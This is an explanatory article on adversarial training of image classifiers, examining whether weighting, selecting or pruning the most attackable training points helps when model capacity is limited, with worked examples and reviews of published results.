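# Data selection for adversarial training under limited model capacity: does prioritising the most attackable points help?

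## What is adversarial training, and what does it mean to prioritise attackable points?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program that assigns an input (in this literature, nearly always an image) to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker can often make it err by changing the image so slightly that a person would not notice. Adversarial training alters each training image to provoke such a mistake, then trains the classifier to label the altered image correctly. Data selection means treating some training images differently from others. One much-studied proposal is to concentrate on attackable images, which the current model misclassifies after very small changes.

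Adversarial training addresses the vulnerability of ordinary neural networks to attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network that recognised 99.2% of the handwritten digits in the evaluation set, but only 6.4% of the same digits after a one-step attack. Their paper also gave adversarial training the mathematical form that most later work uses.

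### The objective and the attack

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

*x* is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and *y* is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that such pairs come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, which in practice is taken over the training set. The parameters θ are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The perturbation δ is the list of changes added to the pixel values, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker can use. *L* is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

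The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the model fixed and looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training step, which keeps the perturbed images fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss. Adversarial training alternates between the two, attacking each small batch of images and then updating θ on it.

The usual choice of $\mathcal{S}$ lets each pixel value change by at most ε, the perturbation budget. For small colour photographs, ε is typically 8/255. These images store brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, so each value can change by up to eight levels.

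Finding the worst perturbation exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Take an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. It has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so 3,072 numbers. Suppose that one of those numbers is 100 in the original, that the step size α is 2/255, and that the attack has so far pushed the number up to 107. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ tells the attacker, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and throws away the magnitude, so every number with a non-zero gradient moves by a full step. If the sign for our number is positive, it goes to 109.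 That is nine levels above the original and over budget, so the projection Π pulls it back to 108. Had the sign been negative, it would have gone to 105, with nothing to correct. (A second clip keeps all values between 0 and 255.)

PGD commonly starts from a random point inside the budget and takes seven to ten such steps during training. Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network.

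### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless the attack is named. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps (PGD-20). Robust accuracy under any given attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's robustness, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed.

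Sometimes the bound is very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced one cause to the loss function. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. This form of gradient masking leaves PGD with no direction to move in, so the network looks robust even if it isn't.

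Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which adjusts its own step size as it goes.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled, which removes the rounding problem.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and searches at random, guided by the network's output scores.

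A test image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the ensemble to 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. For 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. In one extreme case, a CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 79.67% against Auto-PGD on cross-entropy but 40.22% against the full ensemble. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell much less, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and the field has largely adopted it. By 2022 a public leaderboard gave AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

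### The usual test beds

Most experiments use the same few image datasets. The table gives Croce and Hein's 2020 measurements for four of them, with one adversarially trained network per dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | ε | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.3 | 98.53% | 88.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 10 classes | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
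| CIFAR-100 | photographs of the same size, 100 classes | 8/255 | 53.83% | 18.95% |
| ImageNet | larger photographs, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.6% |

These figures are reference points and were not records even then. The best CIFAR-10 model in the same evaluation reached 59.53%, using extra training data. MNIST is close to solved at its usual budget, so a better choice of training points has little room to improve results. SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, is the other common benchmark. Adversarial training on all of ImageNet takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use subsets or smaller versions such as Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

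The networks matter as much as the images because architecture sets model capacity, which is what a model can fit at all, as distinct from what it does fit in a given training run. The smallest network is a "small CNN", a convolutional network with a few layers. ResNet-18 has 18 layers, with shortcuts that carry signals past some of them. Wide ResNets have more channels in each layer. WRN-34-10, for example, has 34 layers and is ten times the standard width.

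### TRADES and robust overfitting

Many methods of data selection build on TRADES instead of on the plain objective. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed it to fit the clean image to its label while separately penalising any difference between the model's outputs on the clean image *x* and on the perturbed image *x′*:

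$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

The second term is usually implemented as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are (*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, 2020). The factor 1/λ controls the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD-20 accuracy rose from 44.7% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. A method that reports only higher robust accuracy may therefore have just moved along this trade-off, so its clean accuracy should be reported too.

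Training time also needs checking, because training for longer hurts accuracy on new data in adversarial training, though it rarely does in ordinary deep learning. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy throughout training. Against ten steps of PGD, it peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to θ), then dropped to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on the perturbed training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. It also lowered robust accuracy by 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet. Larger networks had better robust accuracy but still overfitted.

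Stopping training when robust accuracy peaks avoids most of the damage. Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training, stopped early, roughly matched TRADES's reported result. Later papers often report results for both the best checkpoint (the saved copy of the model with the highest robust accuracy) and the last one. A selection method that beats plain adversarial training only at the last checkpoint may offer no benefit beyond that of early stopping.

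### Three operations under one name

The terms *attackable* and *guarded* follow *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which counts how many PGD steps it takes to make the current model misclassify a training image. A low count marks the image as attackable, a high one as guarded. Once training has such a ranking, there are three quite different things to do with it. One formula covers them all:

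$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, L(\theta,\, x_i + m_i\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Standard adversarial training sets every weight $w_i$ and every switch $m_i$ to 1. Reweighting changes the weights but still perturbs every image. Selective adversarial training leaves the weights at 1 and sets some switches to 0, so the model trains on those images unperturbed. Pruning deletes some terms from the sum, and the remaining training set is called a coreset. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) is one paper on pruning.

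Consider a batch of ten images, three attackable and seven guarded. One guarded image shows a truck, and the model still classifies it as a truck after ten steps of PGD. Suppose each operation favours the attackable images, and reweighting gives each attackable image a weight of 2.4 and each guarded image a weight of 0.4, which keeps the average weight at 1.

| Operation | Form in which the truck enters training | Truck's share of the batch's total weight |
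|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | perturbed | 10% |
| Reweighting | perturbed | 4% |
| Selective adversarial training | unperturbed | 10% |
| Pruning | absent | 0% |

With reweighting, the model still trains on the worst version of the truck that PGD could find, but that version counts less in the loss. With selective training, the model trains on the clean picture of the truck, so this batch doesn't directly make it robust to small changes to that picture. With pruning, the truck is removed from the training set, so any robustness near it has to come from training on other images.

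The two approaches also differ in how much computation they need. Reweighting saves none, since PGD must still run on all ten images, which takes 100 image-steps. Attacking only the three attackable images takes 30, provided they can be identified with little extra computation. The saving is attractive because Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than standard training.

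The operations also differ in how easily they recover from a bad choice. Suppose that later in training the decision boundary (the border between the regions that the model assigns to different classes) shifts towards the truck. With reweighting, the truck's weight goes up after the next round of PGD. Selective training can also start attacking the truck again, but only if it rechecks the images it has stopped attacking. Pruning that happens once, before training begins, cannot restore an image it has removed.

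Each operation can also work in the opposite direction. Pruning the three attackable images instead would leave the truck fully perturbed and raise its share to one seventh. Findings that pruning attackable images helps and that up-weighting them helps are therefore compatible, at least until someone tests both on the same model and data.

### Attackable is not the same as hard

A point's attackability depends on the current model and the attack used to probe it, so it can change as training proceeds. In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, the number of guarded (hard-to-attack) images grew over the run and jumped when the learning rate dropped. Hardness describes how a point behaves over the whole of training. A hard point stays difficult to learn throughout, with a loss that remains high or a prediction that keeps flipping.

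Hard images are often attackable, because an image that the model never quite learns tends to sit near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it, where a small push (or none) causes a mistake. Early in training, though, a great many images are attackable, and the model will learn most of them without trouble. A large network may also eventually memorise a hard image so thoroughly that PGD fails on it, which makes the image guarded by the end of training.

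Mislabelled images cause the most trouble. A dog that looks like a cat and an ordinary cat labelled "dog" may both be attackable, but the first helps the model learn where the boundary between cats and dogs should run, while the second pulls the boundary the wrong way. A better model is more likely to recognise the mislabelled cat as a cat, which counts as a misclassification before any attack and gives the image a PGD step count of zero. Step counts alone would therefore rank the mislabelled cat as more urgent than the dog. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledges that misclassified points far from the boundary could be discarded as outliers, but it does not consider outliers further and gives all misclassified points a large weight.

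### The question

Proponents of prioritising argue that, within a normal training run, even large networks cannot fit every perturbed training image and still do well on new ones, so training has to favour some points over others. They favour the attackable points because the decision boundary still needs work there, while the guarded points need little further adjustment. The opposing argument is that too many attackable points are atypical or mislabelled, and that a model forced to fit them will memorise them and become less robust on new images.

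## Does adversarial training run out of model capacity?

The case for prioritising attackable points depends on capacity being scarce. It clearly is scarce in very small networks. In networks of the size researchers now use, a lack of capacity is hard to distinguish from ending training too early, and some researchers think these networks fit their training data too well.

### Small networks under attack

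Classifying images correctly under attack requires a more complicated decision boundary than classifying clean ones. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that a straight line can separate. They draw a square around each point to show every position the attacker could move it to. Some squares cross the line, so a boundary that keeps each square on one side has to bend. Only a network with enough capacity can produce that boundary.

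To test this, they started with a tiny convolutional network for MNIST, with 2 filters (pattern detectors) in its first layer, 4 in its second and then a layer of 64 units, and kept doubling its size. They trained the networks on clean digits, on digits altered by the one-step attack, and on digits altered by PGD with ε = 0.3. Small networks that could learn to classify clean digits accurately failed under PGD training and gave the same answer for every image. Larger ones did learn, and their loss on the perturbed digits fell as capacity grew. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard ResNet with one whose layers were ten times as wide. Even the wide network was less accurate on clean images after PGD training, at 87.3% compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

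Increasing network size did not make up for a weak training attack. At large ε, networks trained on the one-step attack overfitted to it and had no robustness against PGD.

Even a network large enough to classify clean images well can collapse under adversarial training. Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, describe an MNIST network with 4 and 8 filters that has over 99% clean accuracy after ordinary training but collapses under PGD training. The cross-entropy loss is probably the reason. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, whatever the image, has a loss of 2.3 on every image, and no attack can raise it. A network that tells the digits apart but makes many confident mistakes under attack can have a much higher average loss, because cross-entropy has no upper limit.

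Kim and Wang's own method, SENSE-AT, leaves an image unperturbed if the model already misclassifies it, and otherwise stops the attack before the probability of the correct label drops below a threshold *c*. At the settings they recommend (*c* of at least 0.5), none of their networks collapsed, not even one with a single filter in its first layer. When they set *c* to zero, which leaves only the rule about misclassified images, only that smallest network collapsed. So where capacity was short, weakening or skipping the attack on the most attackable images helped, which is the opposite of prioritising them. However, the experiment only shows how to avoid a collapse on an easy dataset.

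A toy example from the same paper shows a true shortage of capacity. Two clusters of points, one high up and one low down, belong to the positive class. A third cluster, halfway between them in height and a little to the left, belongs to the negative class. A curved boundary can keep more than 99.9% of the points safe from the attacker. If the model can only draw straight lines, a vertical line classifies nearly all the clean points correctly, but it runs so close to the clusters that the attacker can push 99.8% of the points across it. A sloping line between the upper positive cluster and the negative one keeps both safe but gives up the lower cluster, which held 22.5% of the points in the version that Kim and Wang simulated. In that simulation, plain adversarial training kept alternating between two boundaries. More training would not have helped, because no straight line can protect all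 three clusters.

### Do ordinary-sized networks run short?

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* extends the claim to much larger networks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have enough parameters to easily fit every clean image in the CIFAR-10 training set. But after 100 epochs (passes through the training set) of adversarial training, networks of several sizes still made errors on training images perturbed by ten steps of PGD. Adding many more parameters lowered the error by only a small constant factor. Slightly larger values of ε raised the error a lot, and at 16/255, twice the usual budget, ResNet-18 had trouble fitting even the clean versions of its training images.

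Kim and Wang's CIFAR-10 results also suggest that extra parameters improve robust accuracy only modestly. A ResNet trained with SENSE-AT reached more than half the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, despite having 179 times fewer parameters.

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* explains the difficulty by the size of the region that the model has to get right. Ordinary training fits one point per image. Adversarial training has to keep the model's answer steady throughout the neighbourhood of that point, and the paper describes the volume of this neighbourhood as exponentially large:

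$$(1+\varepsilon)^{d}$$

where *d* is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10, *d* is 3,072, so the expression comes to about 10⁴¹ at ε = 8/255 and about 10⁸¹ at 16/255.

This argument is mathematically loose. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the neighbourhood is a cube with sides of 2ε, and its volume, $(2\varepsilon)^d$, is tiny, although it grows rapidly with ε. Volume alone also doesn't use up capacity. If two classes lie far apart, one flat boundary keeps all their neighbourhoods on the correct side, however many dimensions there are. Capacity runs short where neighbourhoods from different classes come close together and the boundary has to wind between them. This happens around the attackable points, so a narrower version of the argument still holds.

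Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) took a different measurement in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, a paper on choosing coresets. They counted how many independent directions (principal components) account for 95% of the variation in the 512 numbers from which a ResNet-18 computes its final answer. The count was 12 after ordinary training and 143 after TRADES training at ε = 8/255. They interpret the difference as a sign that adversarially trained models use up more of their capacity.

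The jump is large, but it is weak evidence of a shortage, since 143 is still far below 512. Some of the jump may also occur because the adversarially trained network has not yet fitted some images. An ordinary network that has fitted its training set tends to squeeze each class into a tight cluster, and the centres of ten clusters span at most nine directions, which is not far from 12. Images that are not yet fitted would have features scattered between the clusters, which would raise the number of directions.

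### Networks that fit too well

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) start from the opposite premise in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They write that modern networks have enough capacity to fit the training data perfectly, even under attack, so overfitting is one of the main obstacles to robustness on new images.

They followed a ResNet-18 through 200 epochs of PGD training on CIFAR-10 and sorted the training images into ten groups by average loss over the run. The loss on the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the loss on the harder groups fell fastest, while robust accuracy on the test set went down. This shows that the network still had spare capacity after learning the easy images, though it doesn't prove that the network could have fitted every image.

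Their theory helps to explain how a network can have enough capacity in one sense and too little in another. A network might fit its perturbed training images with a function that changes gently from one input to the next, or with a steep one, and a steep function is easier to attack at new points. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. For a two-class problem, and under certain assumptions about the data, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on this constant. Without its constant and logarithmic factors, the bound is:

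$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \gamma\sqrt{\frac{n\,m}{b}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training images, *m* the number of values in each image and *b* the number of parameters. The factor γ is larger when the images are harder, when ε is larger and when the network fits the perturbed training set more closely.

Under the bound, a network with few parameters can still fit all its training data, but the function it learns must be steeper. Quadrupling the parameters halves the minimum steepness. For CIFAR-10, *nm* is about 154 million, while a ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million parameters. Because this is only a lower bound on steepness, it can't give the size at which a network becomes large enough. But it shows how a network could have enough capacity to fit its training set and still not enough to fit it smoothly.

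### Capacity and training budget

Much of the disagreement comes from treating capacity and training budget as the same thing. A training error above zero after 100 epochs shows that the run did not fit the data, but not whether a longer run would have. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* says that near-zero error takes either a large number of parameters or enough epochs. A shortage of epochs explains its curves for different network sizes at least as well as a shortage of parameters does, since adding a great many parameters lowered the error by only a small factor. Liu and colleagues trained for twice as long, and needed as many as 600 epochs to reach convergence when they used only the 10,000 hardest images.

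Fitting the training set is also different from classifying new images correctly. Partway through training, a network may have memorised enough hard images to lower its test accuracy while still failing to fit many others. Robust overfitting can therefore occur while training error is still above zero.

A severe capacity shortage and severe robust overfitting are unlikely to occur together, however. Liu and colleagues point out that robust overfitting is usually absent when the training loss stays high. If ε is so large that the model ends up giving every image the same answer, it performs badly on new images but hasn't overfitted. In arguing for reweighting, *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* suggests that, when capacity is limited, the many perturbed versions of guarded images may overwhelm the model and lead to robust overfitting. But a severe shortage should prevent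 overfitting, so this is more plausible for a mild shortage, in which the network can fit most of its training images but only with a steep function.

### Size, training time and data in recent work

Recent high-scoring models give a better idea of what is scarce. Many appear on RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*), a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare defences. Wide ResNets long held the top places for CIFAR-10. The best had an AutoAttack accuracy of 71.07% at ε = 8/255 when Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) overtook it with a vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Wu and colleagues used two, ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2, the second with roughly three times as many parameters as the first.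 They trained both with TRADES on a mixture of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a set of 50 million produced by a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

The table gives training times relative to ViT-B/2 at 2,000 epochs (set to 1), calculated from the speeds they report for each network on the same hardware.

| Network | Epochs | Relative training time | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
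| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 16 | 74.97% |

Training ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised accuracy slightly more than replacing it with ViT-L/2 did, and took slightly less time. The 0.35-point difference is weak evidence, because each result appears to come from a single run. But ViT-B/2 clearly had capacity left after 2,000 epochs, since the next 4,000 added 1.2 points.

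The choice of data had a far larger effect. After 1,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 had a robust accuracy of 56.85% against 40-step PGD when trained on real images alone, and 73.77% when trained with nine generated images for every real one. The architecture and number of epochs were the same, so the network had the capacity for a much better classifier than the one it learned from the real images, and poor generalisation held it back. Wu and colleagues also tested the last checkpoint without early stopping, which suggests that robust overfitting was no longer reducing robust accuracy much.

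*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) also found that earlier models had not been short of parameters. The paper fits scaling laws, formulas that relate robust accuracy to resources such as compute and to the quality of the generated data. A network built using these laws was a third the size of the previous best model and had one point higher AutoAttack accuracy for the same training compute. The earlier model was probably too large for the length of its training run, although better generated data may account for some of the gain.

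The same paper estimates that current methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match people on attacked CIFAR-10 images, even with unlimited data. That would take 25,000 high-end processors about 3,000 years. In a small study in the paper, people scored only around 90%, because about one attacked image in ten no longer fit its label. If training attacks produce such images too, a selection method would rate them as highly attackable, and any capacity used to fit them would be wasted.

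Evidence from other settings is less direct. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the success rate of attacks on pretrained image models fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But that success rate is an average over tests such as random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, and the tests don't include PGD or AutoAttack.

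For text, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies adversarial training of spam classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. It cites an earlier finding that larger models learn more from each adversarial example but need more compute for each round of training. Here too, a larger model did not make up for a weak training attack. When the training attack inserted random tokens (words or pieces of words), models of every size missed the paper's target of cutting attack success to 10%.

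### What model size should reveal about prioritising

If prioritising attackable points helps because capacity is scarce, the benefit should be greatest in small networks and shrink as networks grow. If it helps by reducing overfitting, the benefit should grow with network size, because a larger network can memorise more. The benefit should also be small when the baseline already uses early stopping or plenty of generated data. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports gains on Wide ResNets, but a gain at one size is compatible with both explanations.

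Comparing network sizes after a fixed number of epochs would still leave some doubt, since larger networks also fit more in each epoch. A better experiment would vary the length of training separately. Longer training can fix a run that was too short, does nothing for a network that lacks capacity, and makes overfitting worse. Varying ε would be less informative, because a larger ε makes the training images harder to fit and, as Liu and colleagues found, also worsens overfitting.

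## Why would favouring attackable points help a model that cannot fit everything?

Robust accuracy counts every image equally, so it isn't obvious why training with unequal weights should raise it. If training could directly minimise the number of training images that an attack can flip, equal weights would by definition give the lowest possible count.

Real training differs from this in three ways that could allow weights to help. It minimises a surrogate loss (usually cross-entropy) instead of the count, because the count has no slope for gradient descent to follow. It also stops after a limited number of steps, so weights might help the model reach a good solution sooner. Finally, the aim is to classify new images, so weights might help even if they increase the number of training errors.

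### A worked example with one adjustable number

A small example with invented data illustrates the surrogate loss. A classifier takes a single number *x*, computes the score *x* − *b*, and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. Training can adjust only the threshold *b*. The model's capacity is limited because the slope, which is how fast the score rises with *x*, is fixed at 1. The attacker can move *x* by up to ε = 0.5 in either direction.

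| Group | Number of points | *x* | Worst-case *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded positives | 300 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Attackable positives | 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Negatives | 10 | −0.5 | 0 |

Any threshold between 0 and 1 classifies all 315 points correctly under attack. Training doesn't look for such a threshold, however. It minimises the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) on the worst-case inputs:

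$$300\,w\log\!\big(1+e^{-(3.5-b)}\big)+5\log\!\big(1+e^{-(1-b)}\big)+10\log\!\big(1+e^{-b}\big)$$

Here *w* is the weight of each guarded point, and all other points have a weight of 1.

| Weight *w* | Best threshold *b* | Correct under attack | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.51 | 305 of 315 | all ten negatives |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 315 of 315 | none |
| 0 | 1.06 | 310 of 315 | the five attackable positives |

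With equal weights, the guarded points give a worse classifier the lower loss, even though the model has them right. Each one adds only a little loss, but there are 300 of them, and moving the threshold from 0.59 to −0.51 lowers their combined loss from 16.0 to 5.4. The total loss falls from 22.9 to 16.2, while the number of robust errors rises from zero to ten.

Giving the guarded points a weight of 0.1 removes most of this effect. With a weight of zero, the threshold depends only on ten negatives and five positives. Because the negatives outnumber the positives, the threshold ends up just beyond the attackable positives. In this example, the guarded points should get less weight, but not zero.

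### Mislabelled points reverse the result

Suppose we now add 20 positive points at *x* = 4 that are mislabelled as negative. Any sensible threshold would classify them as positive, which counts as an error under their labels, so a method that favours attackable points would leave them at full weight.

| Weight of the 300 guarded points | Best threshold *b* | Correctly labelled points right under attack |
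|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 315 of 315 |
| 0.1 | 3.10 | 310 of 315 |

The gradient explains the reversal. At *b* = 0.87, each mislabelled point pulls the threshold up with a strength of about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, while each guarded point pulls it down with a strength of only 0.07. Together, the 300 guarded points pull with a strength of about 20, which is enough to balance the mislabelled points. Cutting the guarded points' weight to a tenth reduces their pull to about 2, so the threshold climbs to 3.10. This is so far above the five attackable positives that the model misclassifies them even without an attack.

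Equal weights get a perfect score partly by luck, because the mislabelled points offset the excessive influence of the guarded ones. With 40 mislabelled points instead of 20, equal weights would give a threshold of about 1.53 and misclassify the five positives too. But the guarded points also supply the correct labels that outweigh the wrong ones, and this is missing from the argument for prioritising.

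### Two ways in which cross-entropy misleads

The number of robust errors doesn't depend on how narrowly each point is classified correctly or incorrectly, but cross-entropy does. Even a safely correct point always has some loss left to remove, and the loss on a wrong point has no upper limit.

Reweighting by attackability deals with the leftover loss on safe points. Kim and Wang deal with the unlimited loss on wrong ones. In their method, SENSE-AT, which weakens or skips the attack on points that the model finds difficult, the loss equals the sum of two truncated losses:

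$$\max\!\Big(0,\,-\log \hat p_y(x)-\log\tfrac1c\Big)+\min\!\Big(-\log \hat p_y(\tilde x),\,\log\tfrac1c\Big)$$

The model gives the correct label a probability of $\hat p_y(x)$ on the clean image and $\hat p_y(\tilde x)$ on the fully perturbed one. The second term, the loss under attack, is at most log(1/*c*), which is about 0.69 at *c* = 0.5. A point that the model cannot defend therefore can't dominate training through its perturbed version.

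Truncating the loss normally makes it flat at the truncated points, so the gradient there is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Kim and Wang avoid this by limiting the attack instead of the loss, so ordinary cross-entropy on the weakened perturbation still has a gradient.

Which of the two remedies helps depends on whether most of the loss comes from many safe points or a few hopeless ones. Neither would help much in the example with wrong labels. The cap applies only to the perturbed input, so the clean loss on a mislabelled point can still grow without limit.

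### When the model can fit everything

In the first version of the example, which has no wrong labels, the benefit of weighting depends heavily on the slope. The table shows the best threshold for other fixed slopes.

| Slope | *w* = 1 | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.51 | 0.59 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With equal weights, doubling the slope is enough to classify all 315 points correctly. Once the slope reaches 5, the weights make no visible difference. If training can also adjust the slope, the loss keeps falling as the slope grows, and the threshold approaches 0.5, halfway between the worst-case negatives at 0 and the worst-case positives at 1. Any positive weights lead to this limit, because at a very steep slope the closest points account for practically all the loss.

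Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found much the same in real networks. They trained convolutional networks to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, without adversarial perturbations, and weighted one class by up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights clearly changed the share of test images that the networks called dogs early in training. After 1,000 epochs, the share no longer had any clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which would raise agreement anyway.)

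When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the weights still had little influence, because the network could fit the flipped labels too. In the worked example, no threshold can separate mislabelled points from correctly labelled ones because they share the same *x*, but a large network can often isolate each mislabelled image. The weights then stop mattering only because the network has memorised the errors.

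Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent on an exponential-type loss such as cross-entropy converges to the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest points. Multiplying each point's loss by a fixed weight doesn't change this boundary. If the data can't be separated, the weights change the final boundary, as they did at slope 1. For neural networks, the paper proves that the margin reaches the same maximum whatever the loss weights. The proof assumes that the network separates its training data at some point, that the loss weights stay within fixed bounds, that any regularisation is vanishingly weak, and that the network has no bias terms.

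Those results do not cover methods based on attackability, which change their weights during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the theory to changing weights. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights.) They show that linear models reach the same limit as ordinary training if each weight settles at a value above zero. For the squared loss, they prove that very wide networks also produce almost the same outputs. They also trained a linear model on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one. Training converged to the same parameters with equal weights, fixed weights and weights that tracked the loss.

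Regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values, can keep the weights relevant, but Zhai and colleagues prove that it must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which is based on the squared size of the parameters, preserved some of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same for dropout, but found that the L2 penalty worked only when the classes were balanced.

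Results for reweighting do not carry over to pruning, because removing points is different from giving them a small weight. Byrd and Lipton found that dropping part of one class from the training set had a lasting effect on predictions, and that reweighting the rest didn't undo it. The worked example shows why. With a free slope, any positive weight on the five attackable positives leaves the final threshold at 0.5. Deleting them moves it to 1.75, halfway between 0 and 3.5, and the model would then misclassify them even without an attack. Deleting the guarded points instead would change nothing.

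### Does this theory apply to adversarial training?

These results concern fixed inputs, whereas adversarial training generates new ones at every step. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) studied adversarial training of linear classifiers in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. If ε is smaller than the margin, the perturbed data remain separable, no finite set of parameters minimises the loss, and gradient descent converges to a maximum-margin boundary that takes the attack into account. If ε is larger than the margin, a single set of parameters minimises the loss, and ordinary training with a suitable penalty on parameter size would give the same set.

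Li and colleagues did not study weights, but their result probably means that weights stop mattering in the first case and keep mattering in the second. In the worked example the margin is 1. At ε = 1.2, the attacker could move the five attackable positives down to 0.3 and the negatives up to 0.7. No threshold protects both groups, however steep the slope, so training has to leave one group unprotected, and the weights can determine which.

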